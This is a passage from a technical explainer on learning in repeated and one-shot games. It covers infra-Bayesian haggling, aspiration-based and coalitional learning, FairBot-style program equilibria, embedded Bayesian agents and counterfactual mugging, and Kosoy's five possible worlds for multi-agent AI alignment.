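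Kosoy first wrote that infra-Bayesian agents now converge to Pareto-efficient outcomes, though she added that she had not written out a full proof and that the assumptions were not yet fully understood. She was less confident in a later review of the proposal, which she described as hardly impartial because she had guided the work. There she called the argument informal and said that there was not yet even a rigorous conjecture. She sees two ways to complete the argument. Researchers could require convergence to a haggling equilibrium directly and look for efficient algorithms that achieve it, or they could show that it follows from reasonable requirements on a single learner.

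### Learners with aspirations

Kosoy's review also notes that similar ideas had appeared in work on aspiration-based learning, where a player keeps doing whatever satisfies it and otherwise looks for something better. Crandall and Goodrich (2004), in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, study a very simple version, the S-Algorithm. A player begins with a high aspiration, a payoff that it hopes to get. If its latest payoff was at least that high, it repeats its last move, and otherwise it picks a move at random. After every round it adjusts the aspiration:

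new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × latest payoff.

The player needs to know only which moves it can make and what it has just earned. It never sees the other player's moves.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two such players start with aspirations of about 3 and play more or less at random. Random play earns 1.5 on average, so their aspirations fall. Once both aspirations are below 2, mutual cooperation satisfies both players, and if they reach it they repeat it forever. Mutual defection could also become permanent, but only if both aspirations first fell to 1. With λ close to 1, aspirations fall slowly, so the players have many chances to reach mutual cooperation before that happens.

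Crandall and Goodrich prove that the probability of a nearly efficient outcome can be brought as close to 1 as desired by setting λ close enough to 1. An outcome is nearly efficient if no other outcome would give every player more than ε extra. For example, in a game with two moves each, payoffs from 0 to 3 and ε = 0.5, λ = 0.995 is enough for a probability of 99% if the players have some chance of hitting a nearly efficient outcome in half of the rounds in which only such outcomes would satisfy both. The theorem covers the prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes but not every game. The guarantee can fail when one player has a move that always gives a fairly high payoff, because that player may settle on it before the two find anything better, much as a haggling learner can settle for its maximin payoff.

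The S-Algorithm usually ends in a single repeated outcome, so it cannot learn to take turns. Crandall and Goodrich therefore add "trembles", which occasionally push a satisfied player's aspiration back up and restart the search. In a battle of the sexes with payoffs of 4 and 3, the players then settled on each of the two efficient outcomes half the time. In a social dilemma with four levels of contribution, they settled on full cooperation 86.6% of the time and on an inefficient outcome 5% of the time.

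Arieli and Babichenko (2011), in *Average Testing and the Efficient Boundary*, prove a stronger result for two players. Their players use their own average payoff so far as the standard. A player repeats its current plan if the plan earns at least ε more than that average, and otherwise picks a new plan at random. A plan covers a block of k rounds, because plans for single rounds can leave the players going in circles. Consider this game:

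| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

When each player averages 1.5, exactly one player is dissatisfied in every cell. When that player next changes its move, it becomes satisfied and the other becomes dissatisfied. The players therefore cycle through all four cells, and their averages stay at 1.5. They would average 2 each if player 1 always chose Bottom and player 2 alternated between Left and Right. A plan for two rounds can include that alternation.

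Arieli and Babichenko show that if k is large enough, then with probability 1 the players' long-run averages converge to within a small distance of payoffs that are Pareto-efficient and give each player at least its maximin payoff. The theorem holds for all two-player games except special cases where two outcomes give the same payoffs or the payoff pairs of three outcomes lie on a straight line. It covers the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs that meet both conditions run from (1, 2.5) through (2, 2) to (2.5, 1). Haggling learners aim for the same range but can also get stuck at (1, 1). Average testers cannot get stuck there, because a player whose average is already about 1 is no longer satisfied with a payoff of 1 and starts searching again.

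So simple learners provably reach efficiency, which is still a conjecture for haggling learners. But to bring the averages in the prisoner's dilemma within 0.3 of an efficient pair, the proof requires blocks of about 30 rounds, and each player then draws its plans at random from more than a billion. Arieli and Babichenko also prove efficiency only when both players follow the procedure, and they have no counterpart to Proposition 1, which ensures that a haggling learner does well against any opponent that one of its hypotheses describes. Random payoffs are a difficulty here too. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) notes that research on aspiration-based learning had not examined payoffs that players measure with noise.

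The proved result closest to haggling is in Jindani (2024), *Learning efficient equilibria in repeated games*, which combines explicit hypotheses with dissatisfaction. Each player has a model of how the other responds to the last few rounds, and usually plays something close to a best reply to it. From time to time, the player compares the model with a long sample of play and rejects it if the two differ too much. It may also reject a model that fits, more often when its payoffs are low. Both models and replies may involve chance, which the haggling argument does not yet cover.

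Jindani proves that patient players who run long tests and rarely experiment spend nearly all their time close to an equilibrium with efficient payoffs. The efficient payoffs they reach are those at which both players are equally inclined to experiment. Jindani's example is a lopsided prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays nothing, and a player that defects against a cooperator gets 5 if it is player 1 but only 3 if it is player 2. The cooperator then gets −1. If dissatisfaction depends on the payoff alone, the players settle near (2, 2). If it depends on the payoff as a share of the most that each could hope for, they settle near (2.4, 1.6), because at (2, 2) player 1 would get 50% of its maximum and player 2 would get 75%. The division under Jindani's rule therefore depends on how each player measures dissatisfaction, whereas in haggling it depends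 on how ambitious each prior is.

The players in this model also abandon Grim. When moves occasionally go wrong, one mistake ends cooperation between two Grim players, but restoring it takes two mistakes at once. They therefore defect most of the time, get low payoffs and look for another strategy. Haggling excludes Grim by assumption, because it requires hypotheses to be resettable, whereas Jindani's learners discard Grim because of its low payoffs.

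Kosoy's own main reservation about haggling is that the learner does not seem to acquire any understanding of the other mind. It tries one thing after another until something works. Jindani's players do model their opponent, but the model describes only how the opponent behaves, not how it reasons, and when a model fails they draw a new one at random.

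## Games with three or more learners

When two learners haggle, neither can earn much more than its maximin payoff unless the other cooperates. With three learners, two can reach an agreement without the third. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* therefore makes no general claim of efficiency for games with three or more learners.

Conflicting interests are a harder problem than the number of players. The proposal's conjecture covers any number of players if the game has a single efficient outcome, as the stag hunt does. The players only have to finish their passwords at the same moment. By the earlier estimate, three learners' finishing times can combine in 40³ = 64,000 ways and four learners' in 2.56 million, so four learners with about a million passwords might run out. But each state added to the machines doubles the number of passwords, and by the same rough count ten players would need about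 72 states.

### Shutting out the third player

In the cake-splitting game from *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, each of three players names one of the others in every round. If two name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. If no two players name each other, each player gets 1/3. This happens, for example, when player 1 names player 2, player 2 names player 3, and player 3 names player 1.

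All three players start by demanding 5/12, which any two of them could get at the same time. They try one password after another until two players happen to name each other at the right moment, and those two then stay paired permanently. The third player repeatedly fails to find a partner and ends up with 0.

This result is efficient, because any change would cost a member of the pair something. But if the players are alike, each has a one in three chance of being left out, so trying to pair up is worth only

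2/3 × 5/12 + 1/3 × 0 = 5/18

on average, which is a sixth less than the 1/3 that each would get if nobody tried. No player can fix this alone. If one holds back, the other two find each other and the one that held back gets nothing. All three would have to hold back together, and a haggling learner doesn't act on a hypothesis worth 1/3 while one worth 5/12 survives.

Patient players could keep to equal shares if they already had a common plan for dealing with anyone who broke the arrangement. Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, study such plans when groups can deviate together. In their opening example, Ann, Bella and Carol decide every month which two of them will share a room.

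| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets | | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bella gets | 2 | | 3 | 1 |
| Carol gets | 3 | 2 | | 1 |

In a single month, no arrangement is stable. If Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both gain by sharing with each other instead. Over many months, Ann and Bella can stay together under the threat that, if Bella leaves, Ann and Carol will share from the next month on. Bella would then get 3 once and 1 a month afterwards, which is no better than staying if γ is at least one half. Deterring Bella is enough, because Carol cannot deviate without her. Ali and Liu use the term "scapegoat" for the member whom the others single out for punishment.

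The same method works in the cake-splitting game. The players name each other in a circle, and if any group deviates, the two players other than the scapegoat pair up forever. The scapegoat gets at most 5/12 once and nothing afterwards, a total of (1 − γ) × 5/12, which is no more than 1/3 if γ is at least 1/5. The threat is credible because the two who carry it out earn 5/12 each, the most anyone can get. Ali and Liu prove that sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold it down to, provided no two players have identical interests. Players who always gain and lose together are harder to deter because nobody can punish one without punishing the other.

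Ali and Liu assume that the players share an understanding of what will follow every deviation. Haggling learners have no such understanding. Their pairs last because a learner who could get more with someone else has already dropped the hypotheses that would lead her to try. Suppose Bella has lowered her demand to 2 while Ann still demands 3, and the two lock in. Carol might now be willing to share with Bella, which would give Bella 3. But Bella has already dropped every hypothesis worth 3, perhaps while Carol was still holding out for Ann.

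### Settling too early

The cake-splitting game at least ends efficiently. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* also describes a game that may not. Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3, with these results:

| Requests (Alice, Bob, Charlie) | Alice gets | Bob gets | Charlie gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 2, anything | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

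All three start by demanding 3, which they can't all get. If their demands fall at similar rates, Alice and Bob eventually demand 2 each. They can secure that by both asking for 2, whatever Charlie does, so they settle on 2 and the payoffs are (2, 2, 0). All three would have done better with (3, 3, 1), but by the time Charlie would accept 1, Alice and Bob have dropped the hypotheses in which he does.

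The outcome depends on how fast each player's demand falls. By mixing rounds of (3, 3, 1) with rounds of (1, 1, 3), the three players can meet any demands in which Alice wants at most 3, Bob wants no more than Alice, and Alice's and Charlie's demands add up to at most 4. If Charlie lowers his demand faster than the others, the demands might reach (2.5, 2.5, 1.5), which three rounds of the first kind and one of the second would satisfy. If he lowers it more slowly, Alice's and Bob's demands reach 2 first, and they no longer need him. At equal rates, both agreements become possible at the same moment, but the one without Charlie takes only two players and a simpler pattern. Charlie's stubbornness leaves all three players worse off, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a slightly more stubborn learner gained at the other's expense.

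Learners that can break up existing groups would escape from (2, 2, 0), though they may never settle in other games. Hamed and Shamma (2023), in *Distributed Learning Dynamics for Coalitional Games*, study players who can divide a group's total payoff however they like. As in the S-Algorithm, each player has an aspiration. At every step, a random player proposes a random group and asks its members for their aspirations. If the group would earn enough to meet them all and leave a small amount δ, it forms, its members' old groups dissolve, and the proposer raises its own aspiration by δ. If the proposal fails and the proposer has no group, it lowers its aspiration by δ, though never below what it could earn alone.

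Hamed and Shamma prove that play reaches the core with probability 1 if the core is not empty, and never settles otherwise. The core is the set of arrangements in which no group could earn more in total on its own. Every such arrangement has the highest possible total payoff. If Alice, Bob and Charlie could share their winnings, (2, 2, 0) would not last, because all three together can earn 7 and the pair earns only 4.

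In the cake-splitting game with shared winnings, the core is empty. Each pair can earn 5/6, so in a core split the shares of every pair would have to add up to at least 5/6. Adding the three conditions counts each player twice, so the total would have to be at least half of 3 × 5/6, or 5/4, but there is only 1 to share. Whichever pair forms, the player left out can lower its aspiration until it can draw one of the two into a new pair, and this repeats forever. Empty cores may be common. About half of the random games that Hamed and Shamma simulated, with ten agents choosing among twenty tasks, had one.

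### What a group can guarantee

Haggling learners do not make proposals to each other, so a group can form only through its members' moves. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* predicts that a group will lock in once it has a joint strategy that gives every member at least its current demand, whatever the players outside the group do. If the strategy involves chance, it matters whether outsiders can match their moves to the group's random choices.

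In the first version, they can't. Let C be the group, let σ be a probability distribution over its members' joint actions, and let τ be a distribution over the outsiders' joint actions. The payoffs that C can guarantee are

U(C) = {v : there is a σ such that, for every τ and every member i of C, E[rᵢ] ≥ vᵢ},

where v lists one payoff for each member, rᵢ is player i's reward, and the group and the outsiders draw their actions independently.

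In the second version, outsiders can match. Let μ be a distribution over the actions of all the players, and say that μ agrees with σ if it gives the group's joint actions the same probabilities as σ does. Then

U′(C) = {v : there is a σ such that, for every μ that agrees with σ and every member i of C, E[rᵢ] ≥ vᵢ}.

Outsiders could respond to each of the group's possible joint actions in the way that is worst for a given member. That member's guarantee is now the average, over those joint actions, of the payoffs it would receive.

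For example, suppose two partners and an outsider each show one side of a coin. The partners get 1 each if they show the same side and the outsider shows the other, and nothing otherwise. If the partners share a coin toss that the outsider can't foresee, they both win half the time, so (½, ½) is in U(C). If the outsider can match their toss, it can always show the same side as they do, so under U′(C) the partners can guarantee themselves nothing.

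The second version fits haggling because these learners don't randomise their moves while they act on a hypothesis. Two partners who wanted to show heads half the time would have to follow a repeating cycle, such as heads, tails, heads, tails. An outsider can learn the cycle and show the matching side every time. More sophisticated learners might use cryptography to hide their joint moves, in which case U(C) could become the right standard. In the two three-player games from *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, both versions allow the pair the same payoffs, because its members do the same thing in every round and so there is no cycle for an outsider to learn.

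Robert Aumann drew a similar distinction in 1959 with two definitions of the total payoff a group can secure, both set out in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games* (2024). Under the α definition, the group picks its actions first and the outsiders reply as harmfully as they can. Under the β definition, the outsiders pick first and the group replies. In the coin game, the partners can secure a total of 0 under α and 2 under β. U′ is closer to α because outsiders can respond to what the group does, but it tracks each member's payoff separately and allows the group to mix its actions.

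### Later groups and the haggling equilibrium

Once a group has locked in, the remaining players can discard hypotheses that don't fit its behaviour, which may let them guarantee outcomes they couldn't before. Suppose Alice and Bob have first claim on a tennis court but gain nothing from playing two days in a row, while Dan and Eve can use the court only when it is free. At first Dan and Eve can guarantee themselves nothing, because Alice and Bob might turn up every day. If Alice and Bob lock in on odd days, Dan and Eve can rely on the court being free on even days, and can form a second group by timing their visits accordingly.

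Kosoy's haggling equilibria are the resting points of this process. Each one divides the players into groups C₁, C₂ and so on, in the order in which they form. Write U′(C | earlier) for what a group C can guarantee when the earlier groups keep to their locked strategies. Two conditions must hold for each group Cₘ, where v is the list of payoffs that the players actually receive:

- The payoffs that v gives to the members of Cₘ are in U′(Cₘ | earlier).
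- No group C′ within Cₘ has a v′ in U′(C′ | earlier) that gives every member of C′ more than v does. Otherwise C′ would have formed instead.

A haggling equilibrium depends on what groups of players could guarantee, whereas a Nash equilibrium considers one player at a time. Taking groups into account excludes many of the outcomes that the folk theorem allows.

| Pattern | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium if players are patient? | Haggling equilibrium? |
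|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Both cooperate twice, then only the second player cooperates | 2.33, 1.33 | Yes | Yes |
| Both cooperate, then both defect | 1.5, 1.5 | Yes | No |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | Yes | Yes |

The third pattern fails because the two players together could guarantee 2 each, and neither could guarantee 1.5 alone. Mutual defection passes because each player can be treated as a group of one. The first player can guarantee at most 1, by defecting, and the second can then do no better than defect too.

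With three players, the second condition excludes some attractive outcomes and admits some poor ones. Patient players can sustain equal shares of the cake in a Nash equilibrium, but equal shares are not a haggling equilibrium, because any two players could guarantee themselves 5/12 each. The outcome (2, 2, 0) is a haggling equilibrium, with Alice and Bob as the first group and Charlie as the second. All three players could gain by acting together, but the condition considers only groups within Cₘ, and a group that includes Charlie is not within the pair of Alice and Bob.

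### Does an efficient equilibrium always exist?

Kosoy says that a two-player game always has an efficient haggling equilibrium, and that she doesn't know whether this holds in general. The two-player case holds because both players can secure their maximin payoffs at the same time, so some efficient outcome gives each player at least that much. If the two players form a single group that has agreed on this outcome, neither can guarantee itself more by acting alone, and they cannot both gain by switching to another outcome.

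With three players, a group of all three must also choose an outcome where no pair could guarantee both its members more, and it may be impossible to satisfy every pair at once. The α-core is the set of outcomes where no group can guarantee all its members more. *On Existence of alpha-Core Solutions for Games with Finite or Infinite Players* (2022) proves that the α-core is not empty if payoffs are continuous and quasi-concave in everyone's strategies. Quasi-concavity means that a blend of two strategy profiles never gives a player less than the worse of the two. Ordinary games often violate this. In the two-pubs game, each friend gets at least 2 when they always meet at the same pub, but averages only 1.5 when each tosses a separate coin to choose a pub, because they miss each other half the time.

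An empty α-core would not rule out an efficient haggling equilibrium either. Suppose three players divide a dollar by majority vote. Under any division, some two players have less than a dollar between them and could both gain by outvoting the third, so the α-core is empty. Yet if two players lock in at 50 cents each, neither can guarantee more alone and they can't both get more together. This haggling equilibrium is efficient because the whole dollar is handed out. A negative answer to Kosoy's question would require a game in which every haggling equilibrium could be changed to help one player without hurting another.

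Even if the answer is yes, learners may not find the efficient equilibrium. The outcome (3, 3, 1) is also a haggling equilibrium in the game of Alice, Bob and Charlie, but they reach it only if Charlie lowers his demand to 1 while Alice and Bob are still demanding 3.

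## Copies that meet only once

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. Both run the same program on the same input, so they make the same move. With the payoffs used so far, each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. An updateless agent compares these results and cooperates. A causal agent treats the copy's move as fixed, so it defects and earns 1. The game has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the copy in Omega's place.

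Cases in which copies meet only once first motivated updateless theories. Results on repeated games seem not to cover these cases, because the players have no earlier rounds to learn from and no later rounds that their choices could affect. The same objection applies to a single game against any opponent whose source code the agent can read beforehand.

Kosoy's answer is that an agent can supply the missing rounds by thinking.

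### Rounds played in thought

Abram Demski proposed in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) that reasoning about a single game resembles playing it many times. Logical time is the order in which results depend on one another. If an agent's choice depends on how an imagined game turned out, the imagined game comes before the choice in logical time, even if nobody ever plays it.

Suppose two copies each think for 100 minutes and form a tentative plan at the end of every minute. After minute 10, an agent knows what it would have played if it had stopped there, so it also knows what its copy would have played. By minute 100 it has a record of 99 imagined games where every plan to cooperate earned 2 and every plan to defect earned 1. A learner that keeps an average for each action would therefore cooperate in the real game, just as it one-boxes in repeated Newcomb's problem.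 This works only if the copies make the same experiments. If each tossed its own coin to decide when to experiment, defecting would earn more on average in the imagined games too, and the learner would end up defecting.

Demski's concept is informal. Kosoy's more precise version uses "metacognitive agents", which learn first by thinking and then by acting. She conjectures that learning algorithms are the core of intelligence, and that they arrive at even deductive reasoning because it helps solve problems. Such an agent need not commit to one system of axioms, since it can learn which systems are useful. Ordinary learning theory doesn't cover the physical world because of traps, but thought experiments do no lasting harm, so the agent can make its mistakes in them. By thinking, it also learns how to deal with traps when it acts. The computing power available for thinking plays the role of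 logical time.

Kosoy says that haggling fits into this framework and leads to the same conclusions for games played once. Two agents would lower their demands in thought, so their demands would be compatible by the time they played the real game. Exact copies with the same random draws would have an advantage, because they would always complete their passwords at the same moment.

Other pairs of agents face more difficulties. Each agent has to work out what the other would do in the imagined rounds, so the grain-of-truth problem arises again. An imagined player can also punish a defection, as tit-for-tat does, only if it remembers earlier imagined rounds. Otherwise, the rounds are just a series of separate one-shot games.

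The final round is also a problem because it is the only one with real payoffs. A haggling learner keeps to an agreement because a wrong move would force it to enter its password again, but this threat doesn't deter an agent that knows the game is about to end. An exact copy still has a reason to cooperate, because if it defected, its copy would too. Two different programs have no such reason unless they treat the real game as one more round.

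Kosoy has a formalism for agents that divide their learning in this way. The argument that such agents cooperate in one-shot games is a sketch, and it relies on haggling, which nobody has proved efficient even in repeated games.

### Programs that prove things about each other

Existing theorems cover one-shot games between programs that can read each other's source code. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. But adding a comment to one copy's code would end the cooperation.

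"Modal combat", named after the modal logic of provability, allows the programs to differ. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied programs such as FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate, rather than waiting for each other forever, because of Löb's theorem. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Here, S is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

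1. If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and S will be true.
2. Step 1 follows from the two programs' source code, so the formal system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

The argument depends only on what the programs do, so their code need not match. FairBot also defects against a program that always defects, because a sound formal system contains no proof that such a program will cooperate. Andrew Critch later proved a version of this result for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length.

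FairBots cooperate in a single game without any threat of punishment, and no one has proved as much about haggling. But their designer knew the payoffs in advance, chose cooperation as the thing to prove, and supplied a formal system that already describes what code does. FairBot does not learn, and it has no rule for choosing between two pubs.

In Kosoy's harder problem, the agent doesn't have that help. It meets a long series of other agents and plays each of them once. It can see their source code but has to learn from experience what source code means. It might learn, for example, that a certain line makes programs retaliate and that comments have no effect.

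In Kosoy's populations of strangers, players defected because nobody knew anything about a partner's past. If players could see one another's code, they could reward an agent for being a cooperative kind of program, even without knowing its past. However, the agent may never see the same program twice, so it can't learn by counting each opponent's past moves. It has to generalise from code to behaviour, and its partners' behaviour depends on how they interpret its code. Kosoy says she has only vague ideas about how to solve this, though she believes a solution exists. She suspects that it would be closer to understanding other minds than haggling is.

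### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that can cooperate with copies without reading code or proving anything. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment. Their "embedded Bayesian agent" has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes a policy for the agent itself. A universe λ gives a probability to every history of actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. If the agent gives each universe a prior weight w(λ), its prediction for a history h is the weighted average

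ρ(h) = sum over λ of w(λ) × λ(h).

The agent updates the weights after every percept and after each of its own actions. To evaluate an action a, it uses ρ(e | h, a), the probability of percept e given the history and that action. An embedded best response is a policy that maximises expected discounted reward under these conditional probabilities. Every history and action must have positive probability under ρ, or the conditional probabilities would be undefined.

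The agent's action is therefore evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what similar agents will do. Meulemans and colleagues analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which two copies play many rounds but care only about the current one (γ = 0), so future punishment can't deter either of them. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy, and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over policies. Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting against a copy, and 1 less against an independent player. The agent therefore cooperates when it is more than 50% sure that it faces a copy.

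If α is below one half, both copies defect in the first round. But each then sees the other make the same move, which was certain if the other is a copy and less than certain if it is not. Let m be the total prior weight of the policies that would have defected in every round so far. The probability that the other is a copy is now

α / (α + (1 − α)m),

which is above one half when α > m/(1 + m). For example, suppose α is 0.1 and m halves in each of the first four rounds.

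| Round | m at the start | Probability that the other is a copy | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.5 | 18% | Defect |
| 3 | 0.25 | 31% | Defect |
| 4 | 0.125 | 47% | Defect |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 64% | Cooperate |

The two copies cooperate forever from round 5. But m can never fall below the prior weight of the policy "always defect". If that weight were 0.2, the probability of a copy would stay below 36% and they would defect forever. In a single game with no history, m is 1, so they cooperate only if α is above one half. An agent with proof that it faces a copy has α = 1 and cooperates immediately.

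An ordinary Bayesian agent can reach the same result if one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies its move, and Meulemans and colleagues find the same threshold for this agent. The hypothesis is causally wrong, since the players move simultaneously, but nothing the agent sees contradicts it. The learner in repeated Newcomb's problem made the same kind of mistake when it came to treat one-boxing as the cause of the money.

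Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a high α. If a policy takes 100 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes roughly 100 bits to describe, and a universe with two different policies takes roughly 200. This is a good reason to give any one universe with copies more weight than any one universe without them. But α is the total weight of all the universes with copies, and there are far more pairs of different policies than of identical ones, so simplicity alone doesn't guarantee that α is above one half.

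### Embedded equilibria

Cooperation between copies in a single game is not a Nash equilibrium, because each would gain by defecting if the other's move stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, which has two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own ρ.
- Each agent's ρ gives the correct probabilities for what actually happens.

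Embedded agents provably approach an equilibrium in repeated games where everyone sees all the moves, if each agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe, which includes the agent itself. From some round onwards, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents play best responses to beliefs that are within ε of the truth.

Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each assigns probability 0.99 to both cooperating and 0.01 to both defecting. Each is certain that the other will make the same choice it does, so it expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. These expected payoffs stay the same as the probability of both defecting shrinks towards zero. In the limit, both agents cooperate for certain and observe nothing that contradicts their beliefs.

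They could also have believed that a defection would be one-sided. Suppose each agent gives probability 0.98 to mutual cooperation and 0.01 to each outcome in which only one player defects. An agent that defects is certain that the other cooperates, so defecting is worth 3. As the two small probabilities shrink, these beliefs also approach certainty of mutual cooperation, but cooperating is not a best response. So whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on what the agents believe about defections that never happen.

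In a second concept, the embedded equilibrium, all players share those beliefs. They also use the same distribution over possible universes to judge what a deviation would imply. If a designer has made two agents run the same code, for example, the distribution can exclude universes in which they act differently. Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence to an approximate embedded equilibrium in repeated games if all players have the same ρ. Mutual defection is still possible, because every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium under some shared distribution.

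The guarantee is much weaker when agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards. Any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. For instance, an agent may wrongly believe that changing its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never find out otherwise. Since an embedded agent treats its own actions as evidence, it may even believe that acting differently from usual would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe.

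### A prior over all programs

The convergence theorems apply only if the agents' priors contain a grain of truth. To get such a prior that also covers every computable universe, Meulemans and colleagues use a Solomonoff prior, which gives a program weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the program's shortest description. An agent that plans with this prior is not itself computable, so an ordinary list of computable universes would leave it out.

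Reflective oracles offer one solution. Meulemans and colleagues introduce another device, the reflective universal inductor. It answers queries about whether ρ assigns the next bit a probability greater than some number p, where ρ is a mixture over programs that can themselves query the device. They prove that a consistent set of answers exists, though there may be more than one.

Unlike reflective oracles, the device requires all agents that use it to have the same prior, and it limits how many questions each agent can ask before it acts. The agents therefore plan a finite number of steps ahead and calculate values approximately. They still approach equilibrium if they plan further ahead and calculate more accurately over time. If the number of steps is fixed, they may never reach a best response, as Meulemans and colleagues show with an example.

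Another theorem concerns how closely a Solomonoff prior links an agent's policy π to its environment ν, which may contain other agents. The measure of similarity is

S = log[w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν))],

where λ is the universe that combines π and ν. If π and ν each had weight 0.01 and were independent, λ would have weight 0.0001. If λ instead had weight 0.005, it would be 50 times as likely as independence implies, and S would be about 5.6 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every Solomonoff prior contains pairs for which S is as large as one likes. Such a prior therefore never treats the agent's policy and its environment as wholly independent.

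This supports the idea that evidence about oneself is evidence about others, but it does not show that copies will cooperate. Whether they do depends on how much total weight the prior gives to copies, which can vary with the programming language used to measure description length.

The work is entirely theoretical. Its universal agents are incomputable and must all consult the same oracle, whose answers are consistent from the start. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the agents a kind of "precomputed consistency". Two agents built separately would not share an oracle, so the theory leaves out part of the difficulty of coordinating in a single meeting.

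### The test of counterfactual mugging

Cooperating with a copy does not show that an agent is updateless, because evidential agents do it too. The two kinds of agent behave differently in counterfactual mugging. Suppose an embedded agent will face Omega once. It is unsure of its own policy and gives 30% probability to universes in which it pays on tails. Omega predicts perfectly, so if the coin lands heads, the agent expects a 30% chance of winning the $10,000 prize. Before the toss, that chance is worth ½ × 0.3 × $10,000 = $1,500.

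To evaluate a policy, the agent replaces ρ's predictions of its own actions with that policy, but keeps ρ's predictions of what it will observe after each history and action. On heads, it gets the prize or nothing without making any relevant choice, so the chance of the prize stays at 30% whichever policy it considers.

| Policy | Expected value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|
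| Pay on tails | $1,450 | −$100 |
| Refuse on tails | $1,500 | $0 |

The agent refuses, and it would plan to refuse even before the toss. An updateless agent would compare an expected $4,950 for paying with $0 for refusing. The embedded agent knows how Omega works, but it chooses without considering how its policy affects the other branch.

Embedded agents are therefore evidential rather than updateless. Meulemans and colleagues describe their framework as a form of evidential decision theory that evaluates actions. They mention a version that evaluates policies but set it aside, partly because it is hard to formalise in their setting. They also say that their framework captures some core intuitions of functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless theory. This is true for games between copies but not for counterfactual mugging.

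If the mugging repeats, an embedded agent may pay. Each payment is evidence that it is the kind of agent that pays, which raises its estimate of the chance of later prizes. Suppose one payment raises that estimate from 30% to 31% for every later round, and the agent's later behaviour is the same either way. The expected gain is ½ × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50 in each later round, so paying $100 is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is above two-thirds. The agent pays to improve its chance of later prizes, so it has no reason to pay if the mugging happens only once.

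## What depends on the answer when AI systems interact

Kosoy considers games between learners important for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. An AI system interacts with its user and represents that user in dealings with other people and systems. If it serves several users, it has to balance their wishes. Even a system with one user faces something like a negotiation, because it is unsure what that user wants. For example, an assistant may not know whether its user cares mostly about money or mostly about free time. It has no obvious way to compare how much these two possible users would gain from a plan, so it needs a fair compromise, as if they were bargaining over what it does.

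### Five possible worlds

Nobody knows how good a theory of such interactions could be. Kosoy describes five possibilities, modelled on a list the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo drew up for complexity theory.

There may be no coherent theory of rational behaviour even for a single agent, a scenario Kosoy calls Nihiland. In that case, it would be unclear whether alignment is a well-defined problem, for one user or for several, and we could say nothing general about conflict or about learning human values.

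In one possible world, called Discordia, there is a theory of single agents but none of groups. No principle of rationality would then rule out destructive conflict, so conflicts and failures to coordinate would probably be common even among the most sophisticated systems. There might also be no principled way to align a system to several users, or to handle its uncertainty about a single user's values.

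Agents may instead fall into types, with strong guarantees only when an agent meets others of its own type. For example, players with reflective oracles must all share one set of answers. Systems of different types could still conflict. To learn human values, a system would need to know or discover which type humans are, and serving several users would presumably be easier if all humans were one type. Kosoy compares the types to languages and calls this world Linguistica.

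In Economica, a single theory covers all agents, but some of its requirements make sense only because other agents exist, such as a rule that learners must converge to a haggling equilibrium. Strong cooperation between separately built systems could then be common, but researchers would have to work out these requirements first. The theory would presumably also guide compromises between several users, and between one user's different values.

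Finally, cooperation may follow from requirements that make sense even for an agent on its own, a possibility Kosoy calls Harmonia. Any sufficiently rational systems would then avoid destructive conflict without special preparation. Researchers would still want to understand the theory so that they could align systems to several users, handle uncertainty about human values, and know that Harmonia is the world they live in.

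Kosoy thinks Nihiland and Discordia are quite unlikely and the other three worlds are plausible. Infra-Bayesian learners can already count on their maximin payoffs against any opponent, so the plausible worlds differ in what agents can expect beyond that. Kosoy would call the world Economica if the guarantees weaken gradually as agents become less alike, and Linguistica if slight differences destroy most of them. The distinction matters for AI developers, whose systems are often similar but not identical.

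### Sound learners that do badly together

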